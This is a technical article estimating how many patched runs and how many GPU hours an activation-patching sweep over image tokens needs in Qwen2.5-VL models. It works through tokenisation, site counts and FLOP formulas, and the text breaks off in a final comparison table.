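# Compute and memory cost of patching activations one image token at a time in vision-language models

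## What a patched run is and how Qwen2.5-VL processes an image

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and records its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replacing one activation with its recorded value from the first run. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the activation carried something the answer depends on. The method became standard in research on text-only language models, and researchers now apply it to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. One such family is Qwen2.5-VL, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 in sizes of about 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

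Activation patching takes a lot of compute on vision-language models because each replacement needs its own run, and an image can take up thousands of positions in the model's input, compared with a few dozen for a question. Researchers can calculate the compute and memory an experiment will need beforehand if they know exactly what one run involves and the model's dimensions.

### One prompt pair and one replaced activation

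One example of a prompt pair is two photographs of the same kitchen table, each given to the model with the question "What colour is the mug?" The photographs differ only in the mug, which is red in the first and green in the second. The model answers "red" for the first and "green" for the second.

The experiment starts with a run on the red photograph, during which the program keeps the activations in memory (the activation cache). The model then processes the green photograph normally, for comparison. In the patched run, the model processes the green photograph again, but the program overwrites the activation at one site with its cached value from the red photograph. The site might be the output of layer 10 at a position that covers the mug. The model computes everything downstream of that site from the altered value. Sites can also be coarser or finer than this. Heimersheim and Nanda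 (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list whole layers at one token, single components within a layer and single neurons, and they advise starting coarse.

Good image pairs take some work to make. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used a language model to propose changes such as red to green, then used segmentation and image-editing tools to repaint only the relevant object. They discarded about a tenth of the edits after inspecting them, and kept only questions that the model got right on the original image and wrong on the edited one. Charts are easier because a program can draw both versions. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the exact value of a bar and made the second chart by moving the top of that bar by one axis tick. The two images in a pair should be the same size so that every position in one run has a counterpart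 in the other.

To measure the effect, researchers usually look at logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Let D be the logit of "red" minus the logit of "green" at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer. The normalised recovery is then

R = (D in the patched run − D in the green run) / (D in the red run − D in the green run)

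Suppose D is 6 on the red photograph, −4 on the green one and −1 in the patched run. The patch raised D by 3 of the 10 points that separate the two ordinary runs, so R is 0.3. A value of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and a value of 1 means it restored the full preference for "red". Some values fall outside that range, and Niu and colleagues leave them as they are.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that lower that answer's logit. When each answer is a single token, the logit difference needs only two logits at one position. Numbers often take several tokens, so Niu and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each of the two candidate answers. This score is fairer, but the model has to process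 both candidates after each patch.

Some studies use noise instead of a second image. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added strong random noise to all the image tokens and then restored one component at a time to its clean value. This avoids editing images and requires the same number of patched runs, but the results may not mean the same thing. In a text-only model, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as matched prompts did in one factual-recall task. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. The rest of the arithmetic here assumes matched images.

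### Why each site needs its own run

The two ordinary runs happen once per prompt pair. One pass over the red photograph yields the activations of every layer and every token, so the cache can supply any site. A sweep over N sites then needs one patched run per site, or N + 2 runs per prompt pair in total, so when N is large the patched runs take nearly all the compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that the compute for an exhaustive sweep of a language model grows in proportion to the number of components. Its extreme case is the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which has 2.7 billion single neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of runs by the number of pairs.

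The effect of replacing several activations in one run cannot be divided among them afterwards, because their separate effects do not add. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B. If C requires the "red" signal from both, copying either one alone into the green run does nothing, but copying both flips the answer. If the signal from one is enough, copying either restores the answer in full, and the two separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

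Real models behave this way too. Liu and colleagues restored groups of components together in five vision-language models and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, ignoring signs. The joint effect averaged 0.32 of the sum, with a range of 0.07 to 0.69. A joint run can therefore measure a group's combined effect, but not how much each member contributed.

Copying "red" activations into the green run shows which of them are enough to bring back "red", while copying "green" activations into the red run shows which "red" activations the model needs. The two directions pick out different components in the example with A and B, and testing both takes two sweeps.

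### From pixels to image tokens

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2025) describes the model's three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a language model.

The software first resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, keeping it near its original size within limits that the user can set. Because of this dynamic resolution, the length of the model's input varies with the image. The software then cuts the image into 14-by-14-pixel squares called pixel patches, which are the units that the vision encoder processes.

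Like the language model, the encoder is a transformer. It has 32 layers in all three model sizes. It represents each pixel patch as a vector of 1,280 numbers, and its attention mechanism moves information between patches. In 28 of the layers, attention operates only within windows of at most 112 by 112 pixels, which reduces computation. In the other four, which are evenly spaced and include the last layer, every pixel patch can attend to every other.

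The merger then concatenates the vectors of each square of four neighbouring pixel patches into one vector of 5,120 numbers and passes it through a two-layer network. The network outputs one image token, which is a vector of the width the language model uses and covers 28 by 28 pixels.

By the time an image token reaches the language model, it therefore contains information from elsewhere in the image, which the encoder has mixed in. Replacing it is not the same as pasting in 28 by 28 pixels from the other photograph. Niu and colleagues replaced image tokens from bar charts at the entrance to the language model. Tokens over the part of the bar that had changed gave an average recovery of 0.78, while tokens over the body of the bar, which looks the same in both charts, still gave 0.33. Some of that 0.33 may come from tokens that straddle the edge of the changed area, since the selection included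 every token that touched the region. Even so, anyone reading a map of patching effects as a map of the picture should allow for some imprecision about location.

### Inside the language model

The image tokens and text tokens form a single sequence. The image usually comes before the question, as it does in the example messages on Qwen's model card for the 7B version.

At every token the language model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer draws on and adds to. The length of this vector is the hidden size. A layer makes two additions, which *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) sets out in equations that amount to

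stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector independently, and only attention carries information between tokens. Patching the residual stream at one site replaces everything the model has accumulated at that token so far, whereas patching the attention or MLP output replaces only a single layer's contribution.

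Attention in the language model is causal, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Patching one token therefore leaves all earlier tokens unchanged in every layer, and a program can reuse their stored results from the ordinary run. If the image comes before the question, the activations at the image tokens are the same whatever the question is. Patching any image token would then have no effect for a prompt pair that keeps the image and changes only the question. The activations at the image tokens can depend on the question only if it comes first.

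Since the answer appears at the last token, visual information has to travel there from the image tokens, either directly or through the question. Niu and colleagues saw signs of this when they swapped the legend entries of a chart. Patching the legend's image tokens worked best in early layers. Patching the words in the question that name the data series had a substantial effect in middle layers, as did patching the final token in later layers. As a check, they patched the legend early in the run and then reset the series names in the question to their unpatched state deeper in the model, which weakened the effect of the first patch.

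The same token can also hold different information at different layers, so patching only one layer can miss some of it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the newer Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They patched in the residual stream from another run at the token just before the answer, one layer at a time. Patches at layers up to 20 changed almost nothing. Between layers 23 and 29, the model looked to the panel position of the other run's answer and gave the letter at that position in its own image, so the patch had carried over a location. From layer 30 on, the model gave the other run's letter.

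Patching can also target smaller sites inside the attention block, which consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from the tokens it can attend to, and uses the match to decide how much of each token's value vector to bring over. In the Qwen models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Each query head still has its own output, and experiments such as those in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replace these outputs one at a time. The size of a sweep over heads therefore depends on the number of query heads. Gandikota and colleagues tested all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 prompt pairs, which comes to 230,400 patched runs for a single token.

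### The dimensions of the three models

The table gives the dimensions of the language model in each version of Qwen2.5-VL. Each attention head uses vectors of 128 numbers, so the number of query heads is the hidden size divided by 128.

| Version | Layers | Hidden size | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 16 | 2 | 11,008 |
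| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 28 | 4 | 18,944 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 8 | 29,568 |

The MLP width given here for the 3B model differs from the published table. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* lists 4,864, but the released model's configuration has 11,008, and a parameter count confirms the released figure. Each layer's attention block has about 9.4 million weights. Its MLP has three matrices, each of hidden size times MLP width, which makes 67.6 million weights at a width of 11,008. Over 36 layers the total is 2.77 billion, which matches what Qwen states for the 3B language model without its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). A width of 4,864 would give only 1.42 billion.

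The wrong number probably came from a smaller model, since *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 4,864 as the MLP width of the 0.5B model in the preceding series. Because the arithmetic in a run grows roughly with the number of weights, an estimate based on the printed width would be about half the actual compute.

The running example is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one image of 896 by 896 pixels and 50 text tokens, which include the question and the fixed markers of the chat format. The image forms a 64 by 64 grid of patches, which the merger reduces to a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 image tokens. The language model therefore processes 1,074 tokens through 28 layers, each with 28 query heads.

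## How image size, video length and model size set the number of runs

An exhaustive sweep needs one patched run per site, and the number of sites is the number of image tokens times the number of places to patch at each token. The model's dimensions fix the number of places per token. The number of image tokens depends on the image's size in pixels and a few software settings. It can vary by a factor of several thousand, so anyone planning a sweep should calculate it first.

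### Counting the tokens in one image

Qwen2.5-VL's software rounds each side of the image to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels, and each 28-by-28 square becomes one image token:

image tokens = round(height / 28) × round(width / 28)

For a 640-by-480-pixel photograph, 640/28 is 22.9 and 480/28 is 17.1, which round to a grid of 23 columns and 17 rows, or 391 tokens. The software resizes the photograph slightly, to 644 by 476 pixels, to fit this grid. An 896-by-896 image needs no resizing because 896 is 32 times 28.

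| Image (width × height) | Grid (columns × rows) | Tokens in Qwen2.5-VL | Same, with a 1,280-token cap | Tokens in Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 | 23 × 17 | 391 | 391 | 300 |
| 896 × 896 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 784 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 69 × 39 | 2,691 | 1,222 | 2,040 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | 137 × 77 | 10,549 | 1,222 | 8,160 |
| 4,032 × 3,024 | 144 × 108 | 15,552 | 1,230 | 11,844 |

Dividing an image's pixel count by 784 estimates its number of tokens to within 2% for every image in the table. Doubling an image's width and height roughly quadruples the number of tokens and patching sites.

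Measured token counts cover the same range. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on four benchmarks of high-resolution images, resizing each image to several preset sizes. The counts ran from roughly 37 to 15,000 tokens. Going from the 224-pixel to the 2,048-pixel setting multiplied the count by 34 to 88, depending on the model series and benchmark.

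A program can also calculate the number of image tokens from the output of the image processor, the software that prepares the image. Along with the pixel data, the processor returns the number of time slots (1 for a still image) and the numbers of rows and columns of pixel patches. The product of these three numbers, divided by 4, is the token count. In the running example, they are 1, 64 and 64, which gives 1,024 tokens. Printing them before starting a sweep is useful because the formula above holds only for images within the processor's size limits.

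### Minimum and maximum sizes

Two settings, min_pixels and max_pixels, bound the area of the resized image. A copy of the Qwen resizing code on Hugging Face shrinks both sides by the same factor if the rounded image exceeds max_pixels, and rounds them down to multiples of 28. If the rounded image is below min_pixels, the code enlarges both sides and rounds them up. It rejects images with a side under 28 pixels, or with one side more than 200 times as long as the other.

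According to Qwen's model card for the 7B version, an image gets between 4 and 16,384 tokens by default, which corresponds to 3,136 to 12,845,056 pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels fits within that limit at full size and takes 15,552 tokens. A sweep planned around the running example would need 15 times as many runs if it used such photographs instead.

The software library has a different default. Hugging Face's *Qwen2-VL* documentation page describes the image processor, which Qwen2.5-VL also uses, and gives its built-in maximum as 1,280 tokens. A program that creates the processor from scratch gets the built-in limits, while loading the processor together with the model normally brings in the model's own. With the built-in maximum, a full HD screenshot (1,920 by 1,080) shrinks to a grid of 47 by 26, or 1,222 tokens. A 4K screenshot has the same proportions,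 so it shrinks to the same grid instead of taking 10,549 tokens.

Third-party models derived from Qwen2.5-VL can have even stricter limits. One configuration file on Hugging Face sets the maximum at 50,176 pixels, which is 64 tokens. An 896-by-896 image would shrink to 224 by 224, and each token would cover a 112-by-112 square of the original. A sweep over layers and tokens would need a sixteenth as many runs, but its map would be much coarser and perhaps unable to separate a mug from the table around it.

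A minimum token count can also increase the number of runs. The model card suggests a range of 256 to 1,280 tokens to balance performance and compute. That minimum enlarges an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 448 by 448 and raises its token count from 64 to 256. The sweep then needs four times as many runs, although the image contains no new detail.

### Video

For video, the encoder groups consecutive frames in pairs, and each pair fills one time slot:

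video tokens = (frames / 2) × round(height / 28) × round(width / 28)

A 60-second clip at 2 frames per second has 120 frames, or 60 time slots of two successive frames each. At 448 by 448 pixels, each slot has 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, so the clip has 15,360 tokens, about as many as the phone photograph. Each token covers the same square in both frames of its slot, so patching it cannot separate one frame from the other. For a still image, the processor duplicates the image to fill a slot.

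A copy of Qwen's video helper code on Hugging Face samples video at 2 frames per second by default and takes between 4 and 768 frames. It limits each frame to an area equivalent to 128 to 768 tokens, and the whole video to the equivalent of 24,576 tokens. The 60-second clip fits within all these limits.

The limits can conflict for longer clips. A video with 768 frames has 384 time slots, which would need 49,152 tokens at the minimum of 128 each. That is twice the total budget and more than the 32,768 input tokens listed in the model card as the current configuration. The budget also differs between programs. In MaxText, a library for running language models, the code for the later Qwen3-Omni uses the same limits per frame but a total budget equivalent to 115,200 tokens. For clips longer than a minute or two, the grid the processor returns is a safer guide than the formula.

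### Newer Qwen models and other families

The 28-pixel unit is the patch size (14 pixels) times the number of patches the merger combines along each side (2), and the resizing code computes it this way. The library documentation instead describes it as 14 times the number of frames in a time slot, which gives the same result only because that number is also 2.

Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and the same merger size as Qwen2.5-VL, so each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The 896-by-896 image becomes a grid of 28 by 28, or 784 tokens, 23% fewer than in Qwen2.5-VL. The limits need checking here too, because a configuration file for the Qwen3-VL processor on Hugging Face contains two maximums under different names, one equivalent to 16,384 tokens and the other to 1,280.

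Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026, appears to keep the 32-pixel unit, based on a copy of a configuration file on GitCode, a code-hosting site. The file is for a model that a third party derived from the 27-billion-parameter version. The largest open version has 397 billion parameters and 60 layers, according to NVIDIA. If it uses the same unit, an 896-by-896 image gives 60 × 784 = 47,040 combinations of layer and image token. That is only 1.6 times the figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the larger model has more than 50 times as many parameters and each run takes more compute.

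The newest open model in the line is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which takes text, images and video. Alibaba released its weights in early December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The same formula gives its token count, using the pixel-patch size and merger size from its configuration file. Outside researchers cannot patch the larger Qwen4-Max, because patching requires access to a model's internal activations and Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

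Some recent models use more than one kind of attention layer, and the number of heads can differ between kinds. Qwen3.5 mixes ordinary attention with Gated Delta Networks, a kind that needs less compute, and Qwen4-35B-A3B combines linear and sparse attention. For these models, a planner should add up the heads layer by layer instead of multiplying one layer's heads by the number of layers.

In other model families, image size may hardly affect the token count. InternVL, a family of open models that Zhao, Dang and colleagues tested alongside Qwen, cuts the image into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, with 256 tokens per tile. It chooses the arrangement of tiles mainly by the image's proportions. When the researchers went from the 224-pixel setting to the 2,048-pixel one, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of the questions. Using a smaller image therefore reduces the number of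 runs in a sweep on Qwen2.5-VL, but often not on InternVL.

A study that compares several models needs an image size that suits them all. For *VTCBench*, a test of how well models read long texts rendered as images, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) standardised on 896 by 896 pixels because 896 is divisible by the common pixel-patch sizes of 14 and 16 and the common tile size of 448. Neither Qwen2.5-VL nor Qwen3-VL has to stretch such an image, although they turn it into different numbers of tokens.

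### Both images in a pair need the same grid

Patching makes sense only if each position covers the same part of both images. Two images of the same size always get the same grid under the same settings, but a difference of one pixel can give them different grids. For example, a width of 910 pixels rounds to 32 columns, while 911 rounds to 33.

Suppose the red photograph of the mug is 910 pixels wide, the green one is 911, and both are 896 high. The image tokens run row by row from the top left. Counting rows and columns from zero, the token at row r and column c has the index

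index = r × (number of columns) + c

Suppose the mug is at row 20 and column 10 in both grids. In the green image, its index is 20 × 33 + 10 = 670. In the red image, index 670 is at row 20 and column 30, so the program copies a piece of the scene 20 columns, or 560 pixels, to the right of the mug. The error grows by one column with each row down. The green image also has 32 more tokens than the red one, so the last 32 patches take their activations from the text that follows the red image.

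The program reports no error, since every index it uses exists. It produces a complete map of effects, but the mug's influence is in the wrong places or missing. Patches on the question also land on the wrong tokens, because every word after the image is 32 positions later in the green run than in the red one.

Comparing the token counts of the two images catches the mismatch in this example, but it misses grids that differ in shape and have the same number of tokens. A full HD photograph has 2,691 tokens in either orientation, but its grid is 69 columns by 39 rows in landscape and 39 columns by 69 rows in portrait. A program should therefore compare the rows and columns and stop if they differ.

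Shifting the indices so that row 20 and column 10 match again would fix only part of the problem. The software shrinks the 910-pixel image to 896 pixels and enlarges the 911-pixel one to 924, so the same edge falls in slightly different places in the two grids, and tokens far from the mug differ too. Each image token also has position numbers for its height and width in the image, as *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes. The model works these into the keys that attention uses, so a key copied from another column carries that column's position.

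In practice, the two images should be the same size before the model processes them. Image-editing tools may change an image's size, so the edited version needs checking. The model card also describes how to set the resized height and width explicitly, which puts both images on the same grid but distorts any image whose proportions don't fit. Two video clips also need the same number of frames.

Some researchers avoid varying token counts by choosing a different model for token-level analysis. In *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured several models' attention to each image in a prompt. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 turn different images into different numbers of tokens. The researchers used LLaVA-OneVision to analyze individual tokens because it resizes every image to one fixed size, which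 keeps a direct match between tokens and places in the picture.

### From tokens to sites

With T image tokens and L layers, patching the residual stream once at every layer and image token takes

layer sites = L × T

In the running example that is 28 × 1,024 = 28,672. Patching the output of each attention head separately, with H query heads per layer, takes

head sites = L × H × T

which is 28 × 28 × 1,024 = 802,816. By coincidence this is also the number of pixels in the image, since the 7B model has 28 layers of 28 heads and each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. For this model, then, the area of the resized image in pixels is the number of head sites.

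| Input to Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image tokens | Layer sites | Head sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 image | 391 | 10,948 | 306,544 |
| 896 × 896 image | 1,024 | 28,672 | 802,816 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 image | 2,691 | 75,348 | 2,109,744 |
| 3,840 × 2,160 image | 10,549 | 295,372 | 8,270,416 |
| 60-second video, 448 × 448 | 15,360 | 430,080 | 12,042,240 |

Including the 50 text tokens of the running example raises the number of layer sites by about 5%, from 28,672 to 30,072. There is seldom a reason to leave these tokens out, because the increase is small and the visual information has to pass through some of them to reach the answer.

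The three model sizes compare as follows for the 896-by-896 image. The last column counts key-value heads, the shared sets of keys and values.

| Version | Layer sites | Head sites | Key-value head sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 36,864 | 589,824 | 73,728 |
| 7B | 28,672 | 802,816 | 114,688 |
| 72B | 81,920 | 5,242,880 | 655,360 |

The number of runs does not always rise with the number of parameters. The 3B model has more layers than the 7B model, so a sweep over layers takes more runs on the 3B model, though each run takes less compute. A sweep over heads takes 6.5 times as many runs on the 72B model as on the 7B model, and each run also takes more compute.

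Hugging Face's page on Qwen2-VL describes the default settings of its configuration class as similar to those of the 7B model, but the 80 layers and 64 heads it lists for the language model are the 72B model's values. Using these defaults for the 7B model would give 5.2 million head sites instead of 0.8 million. The configuration file that comes with the 7B model's weights has the right values.

### Query heads or shared keys and values

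*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* lists 4 key-value heads per layer for the 7B language model but omits the 28 query heads. A reader who takes 4 as the total would expect 114,688 head sites, a seventh of the number needed to patch every query head. The smaller count is correct for experiments that patch key-value heads.

Patching a query head's output at an image token tests whether the head brings useful information into that token from earlier ones, while patching the token's keys and values tests whether later tokens, including those of the question, draw useful information from it. In the 7B model, seven query heads share each set of keys and values, so patching one set changes the input to all seven.

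Patching the shared keys and values tests more directly which image tokens supply the information, and it needs a seventh of the runs. Replacing a key and its value together takes 114,688 runs in the running example, and replacing them separately takes twice as many. Neither method shows which of the seven query heads used the information. To find out, the program has to give each query head its own copy of the keys and values and patch one copy at a time, which brings the count back to 802,816.

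To find only the heads that deliver visual information to the answer, it is enough to patch head outputs at the last token. This takes one run per head, or 784 for the 7B model, regardless of image size. Gandikota and colleagues did 230,400 runs of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B. An 896-by-896 image has 784 image tokens, so repeating those runs at every one would take about 181 million runs.

### Sites inside the vision encoder

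A researcher can also patch earlier, inside the vision encoder, where the units are pixel patches. There are four of them for each image token and 32 layers, so

encoder layer sites = 32 × 4T = 128T

For the 896-by-896 image, the vision encoder has 131,072 sites, 4.6 times as many as the 7B language model. Each encoder layer has 16 attention heads, so there are 2,097,152 head sites. The encoder has the same dimensions in all three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so these counts do not change with the size of the language model.

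The encoder mixes information across the image, so patching these extra sites does not localize effects in the picture more precisely. In the first seven layers, a change stays within its own attention window, which covers the equivalent of 16 image tokens. The eighth layer is the first without windows, and from there the change can reach the whole image. The last layer has no windows either, so even a late patch can alter all 1,024 image tokens if it comes before that layer's attention step.

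The processor places the four pixel patches of each image token next to each other instead of following whole rows of the image, and the model then regroups them by attention window before the first encoder layer. A program that counts along the rows will patch the wrong squares unless it accounts for both rearrangements. Replacing the four patches of an image token together avoids some of this bookkeeping and reduces the layer sites to 32 × 1,024 = 32,768, close to the number in the language model.

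### Multiplying up to the number of runs

The site counts so far are for one type of component, one prompt pair and one direction of patching. A study usually has more of each:

patched runs = sites per pair × prompt pairs × directions × noise seeds

Sites per pair should include every type of component. Patching the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of each layer triples the 28,672 sites of the running example to 86,016. Adding the individual query heads brings the total to 888,832. The general formula is

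sites per pair = T × L × (C + H)

where C is the number of component types that the researcher patches whole, and H is the number of query heads per layer, or zero if the study does not patch heads separately.

The number of directions is 2 if the study patches both ways between the two runs, and 1 otherwise. The factor for noise seeds is 1 when the study uses matched images. If random noise replaces the second image, each seed produces a different noisy input, and averaging over several seeds makes the result depend less on any one of them.

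Take a study of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 100 prompt pairs, all at 896 by 896 pixels, that patches in both directions:

| What the study patches | Sites per pair | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 28,672 | 5,734,400 |
| Residual stream, attention output and MLP output | 86,016 | 17,203,200 |
| The same, plus every query head | 888,832 | 177,766,400 |

The ordinary runs add 200 to each total, because both directions use the same two runs per pair. A noise version of the first row with one direction and five seeds would need 14,336,000 patched runs and 600 ordinary runs, since each of the 100 images has one clean run and five noisy ones.

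Multiplying by the number of prompt pairs assumes that every pair has the same number of image tokens. With dynamic resolution, that holds only if the researcher resizes all the images to the same dimensions. Otherwise, the researcher has to add up the token counts pair by pair. If half of the 100 pairs were 640 by 480 pixels and half were 1,920 by 1,080, the total would be 50 × 391 + 50 × 2,691 = 154,100 image tokens. One pass over the residual stream in one direction would then take 28 × 154,100 = 4,314,800 runs, and the larger images would account for 87% of them. The results would also be harder to combine, because averaging them at each image position requires every pair to have the same token grid.

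## From number of runs to GPU hours

Converting a number of runs into GPU hours also requires the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in each run and the rate at which the GPU performs them.

GPU hours = patched runs × FLOPs per run / (FLOPs per second × 3,600)

The model's dimensions determine the FLOPs per run almost exactly. The number of FLOPs per second is much harder to predict because it depends on the program as well as the GPU, so a planner should start with an assumed rate and measure the real one before a long sweep. The estimates here assume that every patched run computes every layer of the language model. A program that reuses results from the ordinary runs needs less compute.

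### The arithmetic in one run

Nearly all the computation in a language model is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 FLOPs. The embedding table doesn't count, because the model only looks up rows in it.

The number of weights in a layer follows from the hidden size d, the MLP width m and the combined width k of the keys, which is 128 times the number of key-value heads:

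weights per layer = 2d² + 2dk + 3dm

The first term covers the matrix that produces the queries and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. The second covers the matrices that produce the keys and values, and the third covers the three MLP matrices. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, d is 3,584, k is 512 and m is 18,944, so a layer has 233 million weights and the 28 layers have 6.53 billion.

Attention also does some arithmetic that involves no weights. For each pair of tokens, every head multiplies a query by a key and then adds a share of a value vector to its output. Over all the heads in a layer this takes 4d FLOPs per pair. Because attention is causal, only about half of the n² pairs count, which leaves 2n²d FLOPs per layer. The total for a model with P weights, L layers and n tokens is then

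FLOPs per run = 2Pn + 2n²dL

Here n counts text tokens as well as image tokens. In the running example n is 1,074, so the first term is 14.0 TFLOP (trillion FLOPs) and the second is 0.2, for a total of 14.2 TFLOP. Attention accounts for 1.6% of the total.

The second term, attention, grows faster. In the 7B model, it equals the first term multiplied by n/65,000. At 16,384 tokens, the maximum for one image under Qwen's default settings, attention makes up a fifth of the total.

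The formula leaves out normalisation and other small steps, as well as the output layer, which turns the final vector into one logit for each of about 152,000 vocabulary entries. Calculating logits only at the last token adds almost nothing, but calculating them at every position adds 1.2 TFLOP (8%) in the running example, and nearly all of those logits go unused.

For mixture-of-experts models, P is the number of active parameters, the ones that a given token uses. Each layer in these models contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, a text-only model, has 80 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. A run on 1,074 tokens takes about 28 TFLOP, compared with 172 if every token used all 80 billion. The "A3B" in Qwen4-35B-A3B likewise stands for about 3 billion active parameters. Such models often run more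 slowly than their FLOP count suggests, because the tokens in an input go to different experts and the GPU still has to read most of the weights.

### Adding the vision encoder

If the program passes the image through the vision encoder again for every patched run, the encoder's compute adds to each run's total. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, the encoder's MLPs are 3,456 wide and use the same three-matrix design as the language model's. With a hidden size of 1,280, this gives 634 million weights over 32 layers. The running example has 4,096 pixel patches, so multiplying by these weights takes 5.2 TFLOP per run.

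Attention in the encoder is not causal, so a layer without windows computes attention between every pair of patches, which takes 4n²d FLOPs. The four such layers add 0.34 TFLOP in total, while the 28 windowed layers add only 0.04 TFLOP because each pixel patch attends to at most 64 others. With the merger and the step that first turns pixels into vectors, the encoder's total is 5.7 TFLOP.

Rerunning the encoder therefore raises the arithmetic per run by 40% on the 7B model, from 14.2 to 19.9 TFLOP. It nearly doubles the arithmetic on the 3B model and adds about 4% on the 72B model. This percentage also rises with image size because of the four layers without windows, reaching 57% for a 4K screenshot on the 7B model.

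We can check these formulas against published figures. *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B used 27.5 TFLOP to encode a set of five phone screenshots (1,320 image tokens per set), process the input and generate an answer. Discarding 1,010 of the image tokens before the language model reduced the total to 12.7 TFLOP. The encoder does the same work in both cases, so the 14.8 TFLOP difference comes from the language model. The formula gives 13.5 TFLOP for the discarded tokens, or 14.6 with logits at every position.

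Their timings show that running time isn't always proportional to FLOPs. On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, the encoder took 308.7 milliseconds and the language model took 156.3 milliseconds to process the input. By the formulas above, the encoder did about 40% as much arithmetic as the language model, yet it took twice as long. Rerunning the encoder in every patched run on that machine would triple the time, whereas based on FLOPs alone, the increase would be 40%.

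The slowness seems to come from the encoder's design rather than its size. Xu and colleagues timed the older Qwen2-VL-2B on the same number of tokens, and its encoder, which has about as many parameters, took 87.9 milliseconds. Qwen2.5-VL is probably slower because its attention windows split the work into many small pieces, which GPUs handle poorly.

A sweep over sites inside the encoder can't avoid this computation, because every patch changes the encoder's output. The sweep covers 131,072 layer sites in the running example, and each needs the full 19.9 TFLOP.

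### From FLOPs to hours

Most researchers would run a sweep like this on a data-centre GPU such as the H100. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 TFLOP per second for the SXM version in BF16, the 16-bit number format that researchers commonly use to run these models. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, that figure applies to sparse matrices, in which a fixed share of the weights is zero, and the rate for ordinary matrices is half as high. Lockwood lists 989.4 for ordinary matrices and 1,978.9 for sparse ones. Qwen's weights are not sparse in this way, so the right peak is 989 TFLOP per second.

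No program reaches the GPU's peak speed, and the fraction it does reach is called its utilisation. The estimates below assume 400 TFLOP per second, which is about 40% of the dense peak. This is a planning assumption for a reasonably efficient program, not a measurement. Applying 40% to the sparse peak by mistake would give 792 TFLOP per second and roughly halve every estimate.

At 400 TFLOP per second, one run of the example takes 36 milliseconds. The 28,672 runs of a sweep over layers and image tokens take 17 minutes, and the 802,816 runs of a sweep over query heads take 7.9 hours. Patching the shared keys and values instead of the query heads' outputs takes 1.1 hours. A layer sweep inside the vision encoder takes 1.8 hours if the encoder reaches the same rate as the language model. The RTX 4090 timings make that doubtful.

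These are the estimates for one prompt pair and one direction of patching, with 50 text tokens and without rerunning the encoder:

| Input to Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TFLOP per run | Time per run | Layer sweep | Head sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 image | 5.8 | 14 ms | 2.6 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 896 × 896 image | 14.2 | 36 ms | 17 minutes | 7.9 hours |
| 1,920 × 1,080 image | 37.3 | 93 ms | 2.0 hours | 55 hours |
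| 3,840 × 2,160 image | 160.9 | 402 ms | 33 hours | 924 hours |
| 60-second video, 448 × 448 | 248.8 | 622 ms | 74 hours | 2,080 hours |

The same calculation for the three model sizes, with the 896-by-896 image, gives:

| Version | Weights without embeddings | TFLOP per run | Layer sweep | Head sweep |
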